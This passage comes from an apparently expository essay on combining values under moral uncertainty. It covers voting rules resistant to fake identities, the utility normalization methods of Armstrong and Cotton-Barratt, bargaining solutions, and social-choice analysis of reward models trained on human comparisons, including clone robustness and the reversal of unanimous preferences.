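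Merging all sources with identical values would make fake copies useless, but a million people who really agreed would then have no more say than one person who disagreed with them. Someone could also get around the merging by making each copy slightly different. Exact copies would also be useless if options were ranked by how well they serve the least satisfied source, since copying doesn't change which source that is, but a person could still invent a source that detests every option except their own favourite.

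In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer calls a rule false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes, which may differ from their real one. A rule is anonymity-proof if, in addition, no voter ever benefits from staying away. He shows that the only anonymity-proof rules that also satisfy neutrality pick an option at random with some fixed probability, and otherwise draw two options at random and choose the one that every vote prefers. If the votes disagree, the rule flips a fair coin between the two.

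These rules ignore almost everything about what people want. If 99 voters prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, each wins half the time. Even unanimity has little effect when there are many options. With 100 options, a favourite shared by every voter has a 2% chance of being one of the two drawn, so it wins at most 2% of the time. The rule therefore often picks an option that every voter considers worse than some alternative. Extra votes can increase any count of supporters, which helps explain why the rule can respond only to unanimity.

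Conitzer's result assumes that extra identities are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) considers the case where each additional vote has a cost. For two options, it finds the most responsive rule under which nobody gains by paying for more votes, and proves that the rule's chance of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. So even a modest cost can make majority voting nearly safe from false identities in a large population, but someone has to impose that cost before votes are counted.

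## Which common scale for values passes which tests?

Once the sources and their weights are chosen, each source's utility function still needs a unit. The first worked example set the unit by range, max-mean and variance normalization, and the winner depended on which one was used. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow attributed range normalization to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other scales looked just as fair, such as one that sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes that person's utilities add up to 1. If everyone evaluates the same number of options, Sen's scale gives each person the same distance from worst option to average, so it amounts to mean-min normalization. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord add mean-difference and median-deviation normalization in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic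 comparisons*.

The table shows all six applied to the first worked example, where source u gives A, B and C the utilities 1, 0 and 0, and source v gives them 0, 1 and 0.2.

| Normalization | Each source's utilities are divided by | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best minus worst | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | Best minus mean | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Mean-min | Mean minus worst | 3.00 | 2.50 |
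| Variance | Standard deviation | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two randomly drawn options | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Median deviation | Average distance from the median option | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Every rule in the table is unit-invariant, yet A wins under one, B wins under two, and the other three produce a tie. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* proposes further tests. One requires that reversing a source's preferences also reverse the normalized utilities, without changing their size. The others are the clone test and the weak and strong irrelevance tests, which split a situation by a detail that no source cares about.

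| Normalization | Reversing a source | Copying an option | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Max-mean | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mean-min | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variance | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Mean difference | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Median deviation | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Armstrong's posts give the results for every row except median deviation. We can check that row with the two sources used to show why mean difference fails. One values three actions at 1, 0 and 0, and the other values them at 1, 0.5 and 0. Both have a median deviation of 1/3. After an irrelevant split into equal halves, their deviations are 5/18 and 4/18, so the second source gains 25% in relative weight.

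Armstrong concludes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that range normalization, which he calls the "dumbest" of the methods, has the best formal properties. But he doesn't find it the most appealing, because he can't see why the worst possible outcome should matter and suspects that counting it invites extortion. Despite its failures, he prefers max-mean, which measures improvement on a random policy. His collaborators Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord chose variance instead.

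### The case against range normalization

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare the rules on sources whose utilities have different shapes. In the next table, each source evaluates ten options, with utilities that run from 0 to 1 before normalization. The last source gives one option 0, one option 1, and the other eight 0.5. The table lists the difference in utility between each source's best and worst options after normalization.

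| Normalization | Nine good, one bad | Nine bad, one good | Five good, five bad | One good, one bad, eight in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 10 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean-min | 1.1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Mean difference | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Median deviation | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The source with nine good options and one disaster is the exact reverse of the source with nine bad options and one good one, so the two should cancel out if they have equal weight. But max-mean normalization makes the first source count nine times as much as the second, and mean-min normalization makes it count a ninth as much. This is a strong reason to reject both rules.

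Range normalization treats the reversed pair correctly, but it gives the source with five good and five bad options the same range as the source with eight options between its best and worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this gives far too much influence to theories that sort nearly everything into two categories. In their example, someone has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a bounded form of utilitarianism, whose outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying.

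Under range normalization, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as moving from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. If the family has four members, saving them covers about 4/20,000,000,000 of the utilitarian range. Multiplied by 0.99, that is roughly 0.0000000002, compared with 0.01 for the lie. She must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

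This is a serious objection to range normalization over all conceivable options, but variance normalization avoids it only if extreme outcomes are exceptionally rare. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, and the utilitarian theory rates options about equally except for a fraction p that are ten billion lives better or worse than the rest. The utilitarian standard deviation is then about 10¹⁰√p, and the lie is permissible only if p is below about 4 in 10¹⁶. Under mean difference normalization, a p of 1 in 100 million would be small enough. Variance is more sensitive to outliers because it squares deviations from the mean.

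The example also depends on which options set the range. Armstrong uses the expected utilities of the policies an agent could follow, so an outcome that no policy makes likely has little effect. Suppose her best and worst policies differ by 1,000 lives in expectation, and the worst policy breaks the absolutist rule 10,000 times. Saving four people then raises the total by about 0.004, while one lie lowers it by 0.000001, so she may lie. The example is therefore a much weaker objection to Armstrong's version than to range normalization over every imaginable outcome.

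### Do theories deserve an equal say?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want theories with equal credence to have equal influence over decisions, which they call the principle of equal say. They want this partly to avoid fanaticism, where a theory with almost no credence determines every decision because its stakes are enormous. For instance, someone might be 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and give the rest of her credence to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value a life equally, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

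One objection to the principle is that fairness is owed to people, not theories. If little is at stake according to a theory, we should presumably represent it that way. The collaborators say they disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think equal say is more useful if no such comparison exists, or if we want to limit a theory's influence despite its high stakes.

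*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism formally and proposes replacing the average with the median, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme values. A theory with little credence then can't move the result far, however large the values it assigns. But medians require a common zero as well as a common unit. Suppose three equally credible theories value x at 0, 5 and 6, and y at 1, 4 and 7. The medians are 5 and 4, so x wins. If we subtract 10 from both of the second theory's values, the medians become 0 and 1, and y wins.

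### Equal distance from indifference

One argument for variance treats a utility function as a point in space, with a coordinate for each option. Functions that value all options equally form a diagonal line, and a source on that line has no influence. Rescaling a function moves it towards or away from the line, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a source's say by its distance from the nearest point on the line. Which normalization follows depends on how we measure distance, as source u (1, 0, 0) illustrates:

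| Measure of distance | Nearest indifferent function | Distance for u | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences | All options at the median, 0 | 1 | Median deviation |
| Euclidean: square root of the summed squares | All options at the mean, 1/3 | 0.816 | Variance |
| Largest difference | All options halfway between best and worst, 1/2 | 0.5 | Range |

The Euclidean distance is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options, which for u is 0.471 × √3 = 0.816. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mistakenly say that the distance equals the standard deviation. The error makes no difference if all the sources evaluate the same fixed list, because every source's distance includes the same factor. It matters if we average over menus of different sizes, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend. If we averaged squared distances instead of variances, a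 menu of ten options would count five times as much as a menu of two with the same variance.

None of these measures leads to max-mean or mean-min, because a function and its reverse are equally far from the line. The choice among the remaining rules is less clear. Euclidean distance is the only measure of its family that treats all directions in the space alike, but this doesn't make it obviously correct. The choice of measure also determines the result of the clone test, because listing an option twice adds a coordinate, which can increase a sum of differences or squares but never the largest difference.

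### Equal voting power

The other argument starts from voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when every way for the others to vote is equally likely. Let S be the combined utility function, and suppose we raise our credence in theory T by a tiny amount p, so we now maximize (1 − p)S + pT. If S puts option B first and T ranks A above B by a gap g, A overtakes B only if B's lead in S is less than about pg. If all small leads are equally likely, the chance of this is proportional to g. Averaged over pairs of options, a theory's chance of changing the decision is therefore proportional to the average gap between its options. So giving theories equal voting power requires mean difference normalization.

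But some decisions matter more than others. Under utilitarianism, a decision about a pinprick matters much less than one about a million deaths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore multiply the chance of changing a decision by the gain according to T, which is again g, so a gap of 3 counts nine times as much as a gap of 1. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so equal say now requires variance normalization. The gain is measured on the same normalized scale that the agent uses to decide.

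The proof makes three assumptions about our ignorance of which functions and menus we will face:

- Relabelling the options doesn't change the probabilities of the possible combined functions.
- Almost any pattern of values for the combined function is possible.
- The chance that an option is available doesn't depend on which other options are available.

It also assumes that these probabilities vary smoothly, so that no exact relation between two options' values is certain in advance.

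These assumptions exclude the cases in which variance fails Armstrong's tests. If A has an exact copy, all theories value the two equally, so we know for certain that S does too. And if a switch can be flicked left or right, usually either both ways are available or neither is. The theorem therefore doesn't show that variance gives theories equal say when the list of options contains copies, or policies that react to the colour of ink.

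Much of the disagreement between Armstrong and his collaborators arises because his tests change the list of options, while their arguments take the list as given, with weights that come from the decision-maker's prior credences. If someone can assign those weights sensibly, copies of an option share the original's weight, and variance normalization has the advantage that it responds to every option, not just the extremes. If nobody can, the result of variance normalization depends on how we happen to count the options, and range normalization is safer.

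### Rescaling rewards during training

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents on small simulated moral dilemmas, using a reward function for each moral theory. Because the agents choose one action at a time, they had to decide which variance to equalize. They measured the variance of each theory's values over the actions available in a state, then averaged it over the states the agent would encounter. This average depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the normalization, so both have to converge together during training.

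They also tried giving theories equal budgets to spend on votes for or against actions, much as in Yudkowsky's auction. The budgets made the agent more resistant to irrelevant alternatives than variance normalization did, but created two other problems. A theory would spend its whole budget on the action it valued most, even if it valued a compromise almost as much, so the compromise couldn't win. Raising the stakes for one theory also didn't increase its influence. Variance normalization avoids both problems by using the theories' actual values instead of strategic votes.

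The same kind of rescaling can help language models learn from several rewards. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to one prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. With several reward functions, the usual version adds the rewards, then divides the total by its standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the training signal under the usual method has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, compared with 0.71 for each under MO-GRPO.

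In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese. The usual method raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was in English and scored 0.99 for readability. Normalizing the rewards separately raised both scores slightly, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. In 68.8% of comparisons, a separate language model preferred these translations to the original model's, compared with 35.6% for the usual method.

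Equal influence is the wrong aim if developers chose unequal scales on purpose. *Plan-R1* (2025), on planning trajectories, warns that dividing by the standard deviation within each group can distort training when the scales express priorities. For example, a group with a safe route worth 0 and a collision worth −100 gets the same rescaled rewards as a group with a smooth route worth 0 and a slightly bumpy one worth −1. Normalizing within a menu has the same drawback.

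*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation, then keeps them fixed for the rest of training, because updating them would change the rewards' relative units as the model learned. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use fixed prior credences for a similar reason.

### Can one good serve as a yardstick?

We could also choose something that all sources value and set its worth equal across them. In comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested using one dollar. He thought this would lead to saner behaviour than range normalization, which lets extremely unlikely possibilities determine what we do. A theory that places little value on money would get enormous weight, so he proposed replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the decision-maker owns.

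Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar measures only how a theory values small changes, and two nearly identical utility functions can value small changes very differently. Christiano replied that most decisions concern small changes. He then noticed a worse problem, caused by a sign error in his reasoning. He had assumed that a theory would lose weight as it received more money, but it gains weight.

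For example, suppose we have $100 and credences of 60% and 40% in two theories, and each theory's value is the logarithm of the money spent on it. At an even split, one more dollar is worth the same on both, and the best division is $60 and $40. At that division, one more dollar is worth 1/60 on the first theory and 1/40 on the second. To make these equal, we multiply the first theory's utilities by 60 and the second's by 40, and the best division becomes about $69 and $31. If we keep repeating this, the first theory ends up with all the money. Christiano concluded that the method might still work for learning one person's values, but not for moral uncertainty. He also suggested dividing resources between theories for now and leaving most of the negotiation to people who understand aggregation better.

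Philosophers have proposed common scales that don't involve money. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes Jacob Ross's suggestion to find two possibilities that the theories don't dispute, and set the difference in value between them to be equal in both theories. Tarsney similarly looks for a source of value that both theories recognize, such as pleasure. These methods work well for theories that overlap, but not if one theory values only happiness and the other only virtue. They also can't supply a scale for a theory that only ranks options.

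Even when theories overlap, they may agree in more than one place. Average and total utilitarianism value a person's welfare equally in a world with one inhabitant. If we equate them there, then in a world of eight billion people, one person's gain counts eight billion times as much on the total view. If we instead equate them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, that same gain in the world of eight billion counts about 10⁹⁰ times as much on the average view. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this case to argue that a scale that looks neutral can strongly favor one theory.

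### Baselines other than a random policy

Armstrong later proposed a baseline that fixes several of max-mean's faults. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he replaces the random policy with a random dictator, who draws a source according to the weights and follows that source's favourite policy. Each source's utilities are divided by

uᵢ(favourite of i) − Σⱼ pⱼuᵢ(favourite of j),

where pⱼ is the weight of source j. The divisor is the amount that source i would gain by having its own favourite instead of the random dictator's choice.

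Copying an option or adding one that is nobody's favourite doesn't change this amount. In the earlier case where u and v had weights of 0.55 and 0.45, adding the losing option D made B win under range, max-mean and variance normalization. With the random-dictator baseline, A wins by 1.22 to 0.82 whether or not D is available.

But the method counts weights twice. Suppose two sources have weights of 90% and 10%, and each considers the other's favourite the worst option. The random dictator gives the first source 90% of what it could gain and the second 10%, so their divisors are 0.1 and 0.9. Once multiplied by the weights, the first source counts 81 times as much as the second instead of nine times. Armstrong recognized the problem, but the repairs he considered made the result discontinuous. The baseline can also jump when a source's favourite changes, as the measure based on favourites did.

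A commenter worried that a random dictator never chooses an option that is everyone's second choice. Armstrong replied that the dictator only sets the scale. Suppose three or more equally weighted sources each value a different favourite at 1, a shared compromise at 0.5 and everything else at 0. All the sources have the same divisor, so the compromise has the highest total.

Wei Dai raised a harder problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe is 1,000 times larger than we thought, and that total utilitarianism's stakes grow in proportion. If its stakes are 1 in the smaller universe, they average 10.99. Dividing by this average makes its stakes 91 if we learn the universe is large and 0.09 if we learn it is small. A rival theory whose stakes don't depend on size stays at 1, so learning the universe's size could give either theory almost complete control. Armstrong considered normalizing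 separately for each possible size, but this would reduce total utilitarianism's weight exactly when its stakes are higher. Anyone who wants a theory's stakes to be higher in some situations than in others has to accept a shift like this, although they may dispute its size.

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* explains several scales in terms of how much utility a source would give up to change who is in control. Range normalization equalizes what sources would give up to take control from someone who wants the opposite, and max-mean equalizes what they would give up to take control from a random process. Mean-min equalizes what they would give up to replace someone who wants the opposite with a random process. Mean difference equalizes what they would give up to get the better of two random outcomes instead of the worse. These amounts are in each source's own units, so they explain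 what a rule equalizes but don't show that the amounts are really equal. Variance doesn't fit this scheme because it squares utilities, but the voting-power argument interprets it as the expected benefit of a little more credence.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's product rule avoids the choice of units, and so does a bargaining solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. Their solution sets each party's utility to 0 at the baseline and to 1 at the best outcome that party could get without leaving anyone below the baseline. It then chooses the outcome that makes the parties' normalized gains equal and as large as possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition on removing options with a requirement that a party never end up worse off when new options increase the most it could get at every level of the other party's utility.

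Take the earlier bargaining example, with options worth (1, 0.3), (0.5, 0.7) and (0, 1), and a baseline of (0, 0). If the parties may gamble, three rules that use the same baseline choose differently:

| Rule | What it chooses | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of normalized gains | The first option | 1 | 0.3 |
| Nash's product | A gamble on the first two options | 0.69 | 0.55 |
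| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Another gamble on the first two options | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution guarantees the parties equal shares of their possible gains, which maximizing a sum doesn't. But in general, no utility function on the options could produce this choice. The solution ranks a gamble with a 22% chance of the first option and a 78% chance of the second strictly above either option for certain, which an expected-utility maximizer never does. For this reason, Peitler and Schlag reject both this solution and Nash's as ways of forming a social preference. Someone who insists on equal shares therefore has to give up maximizing a single expected utility.

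### Incentives to misreport

If people supply their own utility functions, they may exaggerate. Normalization stops them from gaining influence by rescaling their numbers, but they can still gain it by changing the shape of the function.

Suppose a voter values A, B and C at 1, 0.7 and 0, and everyone else's normalized utilities for them add up to 8, 10 and 10.8. If she reports honestly under range normalization, C beats B by 10.8 to 10.7. If she reports B as 1, B wins with 11. Reporting values between 0 and 1 gives a voter less influence than she could have, so strategic voters report only zeros and ones. The procedure then becomes approval voting, in which people approve or disapprove of each option, and loses the information about strength of preference that was the reason for collecting utilities.

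Variance normalization discourages this kind of exaggeration, because pushing options to the extremes increases the standard deviation, which shrinks every gap. If all pairs of options are equally likely to be in close contention, a voter does best by reporting honestly. The chance that her report changes the choice between two options is proportional to the reported gap, and her benefit from the change is proportional to the true gap. Her expected benefit is therefore proportional to the covariance between her reported and true utilities. Because normalization fixes the variance of her report, this covariance is largest when the report matches her true utilities.

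The argument fails if she knows which options are in contention. After variance normalization, the honest report puts B ahead of C by 1.67. If she knows that A can't win, she can report 0.5, 1 and 0, which widens the gap to 2.45. We could prevent this by weighting each option in the variance by its chance of being in contention, but if people disagree about those chances, no single set of weights makes honesty best for everyone. Armstrong reports a similar limit on Cotton-Barratt's result, which protects against lying only when a source doesn't know what the others want.

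Someone who is merely unsure which moral theory is true doesn't face the problem of lying, because they work out each theory's values themselves. Ecoffet and Lehman likewise calculated each theory's values directly. The problem arises when an AI learns values from people who know their answers will influence what it does. Armstrong notes that none of the normalizations he compared is immune to lying.

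## Do reward models trained on human comparisons pass these tests?

Developers of language models usually fit a reward model to annotators' choices between pairs of responses and rarely ask people for utility functions. When annotators disagree, the fitted rewards are a compromise between their values, so we can test a reward model like any other aggregation procedure.

### How a reward model counts votes

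Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is t higher than its rival's wins their comparison with probability σ(t). Training penalizes each recorded choice by

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The penalty is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. Developers look for the rewards that minimize the total penalty.

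To see what these rewards measure, suppose that many people compare every pair of responses to one prompt, and that each response can have any reward at all. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. At the minimum, the derivative of the total penalty with respect to r(y) is zero, which gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z),

where both sums run over all the other responses z. Divided by the number of rivals, the right side is the Borda score of y, the chance that a random person prefers y to a random rival. The left side is the model's prediction of that score. If we add 1/2 to both sides, as if y tied with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the reward for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

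*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The equation has no finite solution if one response wins every comparison, because raising that response's reward always lowers the penalty. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty on large rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that this preserves the ranking by Borda score.

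Like the Borda count, this idealized reward model is neutral but fails pairwise IIA. It is anonymous if all annotators label the same comparisons. (Someone who labels twice as many counts twice as much.)

Reward models trained on human comparisons pass the unit invariance test if annotators always pick the response they prefer, because multiplying one person's utilities by 10 then changes none of their choices. They fail if annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, because the same change makes that person pick their preferred response more often. Stronger preferences then have more influence, but nobody's influence on a comparison can exceed one full vote.

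Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. A response preferred by 51% of annotators is then treated as if all of them preferred it, and the fitted rewards follow Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Adding a copy of an option can also change the ranking under this rule. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three tie with one win each. Adding a copy of C gives B a second win, while A still has one and C has one and a half, counting its tie with the copy as half a win, so B comes first.

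### A copied response can change the winner

The standard method, which doesn't use majority labels, has the same weakness. Suppose 35% of annotators rank three responses ABC, 15% rank them BAC, 25% BCA and 25% CAB. A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.75, and A beats C with probability 0.5. The table gives each response's average win rate against the others and its fitted reward, with C's reward set to 0.

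| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.375 |
| Reward | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Win rate with a copy of A | 0.533 | 0.517 | 0.417 |
| Reward with a copy of A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |

B leads at first. Adding a copy of A gives B a second option that it usually loses to, while A only ties with its copy, so A takes the lead even though nobody's preferences have changed.

The rewards differ by less than 0.1 in both cases, but the next stage of training can magnify small gaps. That stage rewards the language model for high-scoring responses and penalizes it for departing from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by

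exp(β(r(A) − r(B))),

where β is larger when the penalty for departing is weaker. If the original model was equally likely to give either response and β is 50, the trained model favours B by about 30 to 1 without the copy, and favours A by about 12 to 1 with it.

Language models can phrase one answer in many ways, and the number of versions in the training data depends largely on how developers sampled and filtered the responses.

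### A loss that discounts near-copies

Merging exact copies before training would not deal with near-copies, so Procaccia and colleagues ask for a kind of continuity. They represent each response as a point in space, as an embedding model does when it turns text into a list of numbers. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any positive limit we set, adding a response close enough to an existing one changes every existing reward by less than that limit. The two near-copies must also get nearly equal rewards. The required closeness may depend on which responses are already on the list.

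The standard method fails even when the new response is an exact copy. To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues give each response y a weight w(y), equal to the share of the whole space that lies closer to y than to any other response on the list. They then multiply the penalty for each comparison of y with z by w(y)w(z), and weight the extra penalty on large rewards in the same way. The new optimum ranks responses by a weighted win rate,

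Σ w(z)P(y, z),

where the sum now includes y itself, counted as a tie. This is the remedy MacAskill proposed for the Borda rule in moral philosophy, where each option has a size, but here distances between responses determine the sizes.

If A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3, their weighted win rates are 0.533, 0.55 and 0.417. A copy of A shares A's weight, so the rates stay the same and B keeps its lead. Adding a near-copy shifts the weights of the other responses slightly, and the original and the near-copy may share their weight unequally. In one of the paper's examples, three responses are at corners of a square. A fourth, placed close to one of them, takes nearly all of that response's weight, which falls from 0.375 to 0.025. The other two lose only 0.035 and 0.01.

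The proof that the weighted method is robust assumes that each annotator's utility changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two responses. This is plausible when the responses differ only by a synonym, but much less so if adding "not" reverses a response's advice while barely moving it in the embedding. The assumption still holds for a large enough multiple, but the guarantee then covers only responses that are extremely close together. The guarantee also weakens if some response already has very little weight.

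The result also depends on the distances. In the example with A, B and C, B wins only if C has a weight above 2/7. Suppose one embedding puts A, B and C at 0, 0.2 and 1 on a line from 0 to 1. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and B beats A by 0.59 to 0.55. If another embedding puts them at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, C lies between the others and has a weight of only 0.1, so A wins by 0.545 to 0.48. The method is robust with either embedding, but the choice of embedding decides the winner. Weighting also creates a new way to influence the result. A response far from all the others gets a large weight, so someone could help their favourite by adding a bizarre response that it beats easily.

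Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on the request "Describe Paris", with the language model GPT-4o-mini writing the descriptions and playing the annotators. It had instructions to represent three groups:

| Share of annotators | Really likes | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

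If the simulated annotators follow these instructions exactly, descriptions focused on romance have an average win rate of 0.55, against 0.5 for art and 0.45 for food. Adding descriptions of restaurants, which are almost the same as descriptions of food, lowers romance's win rate to 0.5 and raises art's to 0.57, because art usually beats food and food usually beats romance.

The experiment gave the same result. With 1,000 comparisons in each dataset, neural networks trained by the standard method gave romance the highest average reward before the researchers added the restaurant descriptions, and art the highest afterwards. Under the weighted method, the average rewards hardly changed. This is encouraging because each response appeared in only one comparison, while the theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair. But the researchers designed this population and dataset to expose the problem,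 and they note that they didn't measure how common near-copies are in practice.

### A preference everyone shares can be reversed

The idealized reward model always respects unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to it, so y has the higher win rate. But real reward models compute rewards from features of the text, so changing the reward of one response changes the rewards of others.

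The simplest reward model is linear. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a model can give a lower reward to the response that every annotator prefers, even when training finds the best coefficients. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry penalty and a broad class of similar ones.

Four responses with two features are enough to produce a reversal. Suppose two annotators care only about helpfulness and a third cares only about harmlessness, and all three compare every pair.

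| | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 20 | 21 | 30 | 80 |
| Harmlessness | 80 | 85 | 20 | 10 |
| Average win rate | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Fitted linear reward | 0 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

E is better than D on both features, so all three annotators prefer it, but the linear model ranks E last. The model's best coefficients are about 0.00765 for each point of helpfulness and −0.00575 for each point of harmlessness.

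The negative coefficient on harmlessness comes mainly from F. Two of the three annotators prefer F to D, although F is only slightly more helpful and far less harmless. The model can fit such a clear win only by giving harmlessness a negative weight, and this puts E below D because E's main advantage over D is that it is more harmless. Ranking E above D would worsen the fit to the comparisons with F. It would also barely reduce the penalty for the comparison of D with E, because their features are so similar that their rewards can hardly differ.

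Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the problem to limits on the size of the coefficients. They show that even a single annotator's preference can be reversed under a cap. Training then favors the comparisons that reduce the penalty most, which tend to be those between very different responses or along directions that occur often in the data. Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect without a cap. If some people prefer G to D and others prefer D to G, a large gap in either direction incurs a heavy penalty, so the coefficients can't grow large enough to satisfy every unanimous preference.

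Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the theorem matters more when the sources are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a model compares responses according to a list of rules. Hundreds of annotators rarely all agree, but if the three sources are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often be better on all of them, and we would certainly want it to get the higher reward.

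### Do more flexible models help?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that letting rewards depend on the features in more complicated ways does not avoid the problem, for any fixed amount of flexibility of the kinds they study. Their first theorem covers polynomials, which can include squares and products of features. For any maximum degree d, they construct d(d + 1) + 2 responses for which the best polynomial reverses a unanimous preference. That is 4 responses for a linear model, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10. Two features and three voters always suffice.

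The construction starts with two responses in the same place and works out the rewards that an unrestricted model would give to all the responses. Call the two features x and y. The construction then positions the other responses so that −x − y is the only polynomial of the allowed degree that produces exactly those rewards. Finally, it slightly increases both features of one of the two coinciding responses. One group of voters cares only about x and the other only about y, so everyone now prefers the response that moved. But the best polynomial is still very close to −x − y, which falls when x and y rise, so it gives the preferred response a lower reward than the one that stayed in place.

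Their second theorem extends the result to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the network's parameters have a suitable upper limit. The number of responses in this construction grows roughly with the cube of the width. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that similar failures exist for deeper networks and for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

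This construction therefore needs a larger and more carefully arranged set of responses to make a more flexible model fail. The failure disappears if the model can fit each response's reward independently. For example, a linear model with two features can assign any rewards to three responses whose feature vectors don't lie on one line, and the best Bradley–Terry fit then respects unanimity whenever its rewards are finite.

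### Do better comparisons help?

Developers can also choose which comparisons to collect. A linear model's prediction for a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the training data, if these differences point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. They assume that each voter's values are linear in the same features and that at least two voters want different things.

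With such even data and the size of the coefficients held fixed, each voter's penalty depends only on the angle between the model's coefficient vector and the voter's own. If the model ranks some unanimous improvement the wrong way, turning its vector towards that improvement can reduce its angle to every voter's vector at once. This lowers every voter's penalty, so the original coefficients couldn't have been the best.

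Both conditions matter. If directions are uniform but lengths vary with direction, as they would if every arrow ended on an ellipse, the Bradley–Terry fit can again reverse a unanimous preference. Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the penalty. Making the directions uniform is much harder, because they would have to reweight their data or collect comparisons in the missing directions. The proof covers only the ideal case where every direction is present. Uniformity also depends on how we describe the responses. If we stretch one feature by using a smaller unit for it, arrows that pointed equally in all directions bunch together. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether any embedding offers a meaningful standard for balance.

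Even with uniform data, the model may contradict the majority on some pairs when another ranking would match the majority on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this stronger condition, matching the majority on every pair whenever a ranking can, is desirable. If 51% of the votes come from one set of values and 49% from another, the condition requires the model to follow the first set entirely, and to switch completely to the second if two percentage points of the votes change sides. In many cases, a compromise would be better.

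### Building the requirements into training

We can instead require unanimity and majority agreement directly. Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that fills the ranking from the top. It considers responses in order of their Copeland scores and places each one only if some linear reward allows that position without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule passes both tests if every annotator's ranking is linear in the features. This is a strong assumption, and if it is false, the rule may return nothing.

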